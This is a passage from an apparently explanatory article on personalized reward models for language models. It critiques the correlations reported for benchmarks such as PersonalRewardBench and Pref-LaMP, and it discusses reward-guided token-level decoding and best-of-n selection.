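The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 when the reward models were used to choose answers and 0.37 when they were used for training. On PersonalRewardBench, no correlation exceeded 0.15. But with only six models, a random ranking would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The least accurate of the six, at about 54%, led to the second-best answers in both tests. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each model's accuracy comes from hundreds of comparisons. This makes the individual accuracies precise, but each correlation is still calculated from only six models.

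None of the six models received any information about the user, so the correlation also can't show whether better per-user predictions lead to better answers. The best model on the benchmark reached about 75% without this information. Human raters found the chosen answers somewhat more relevant and helpful in general, which may explain part of that score.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* did test per-user reward models, but in a more demanding role. It used them to guide a language model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Among the likeliest next tokens $v$, the system picks the one with the highest

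$$\log\pi(v)+\lambda\,r_i(v),$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the language model's probability for the token, $r_i(v)$ is the user's reward for the text so far with that token added, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished text, although most methods train it on complete answers.

To avoid relying on a judge, the paper compared the output with the user's own writing. In its benchmark, Pref-LaMP, a language model writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and the score measures how many words it shares with the real title. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the overlap score was 46.0 using either a pooled reward model with 85% accuracy or a LoRe model with 66%, and 45.5 using no reward model. Across methods, the correlation between accuracy and overlap was slightly negative.

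The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Showing the language model some of the researcher's earlier abstracts and titles scored 48.9, better than any reward model. SynthesizeMe's results likewise suggest that a user's own examples are more useful than a summary of them.

Pref-LaMP, however, is an imperfect test of taste. The rejected title in each pair belongs to someone else's paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author's style. The nearly identical overlap scores also suggest that the guidance hardly changed the titles, in which case even a perfect model of the user might have made little difference.

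PReF can also choose between complete answers, but the *Selection Crisis* paper considers this too slow for practical use. With more candidates, a flawed reward model is also more likely to pick an answer it overrates. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), one version of a personalised reward model selected worse texts as the number of candidates grew, while the full version kept its lead over the simplified ones.
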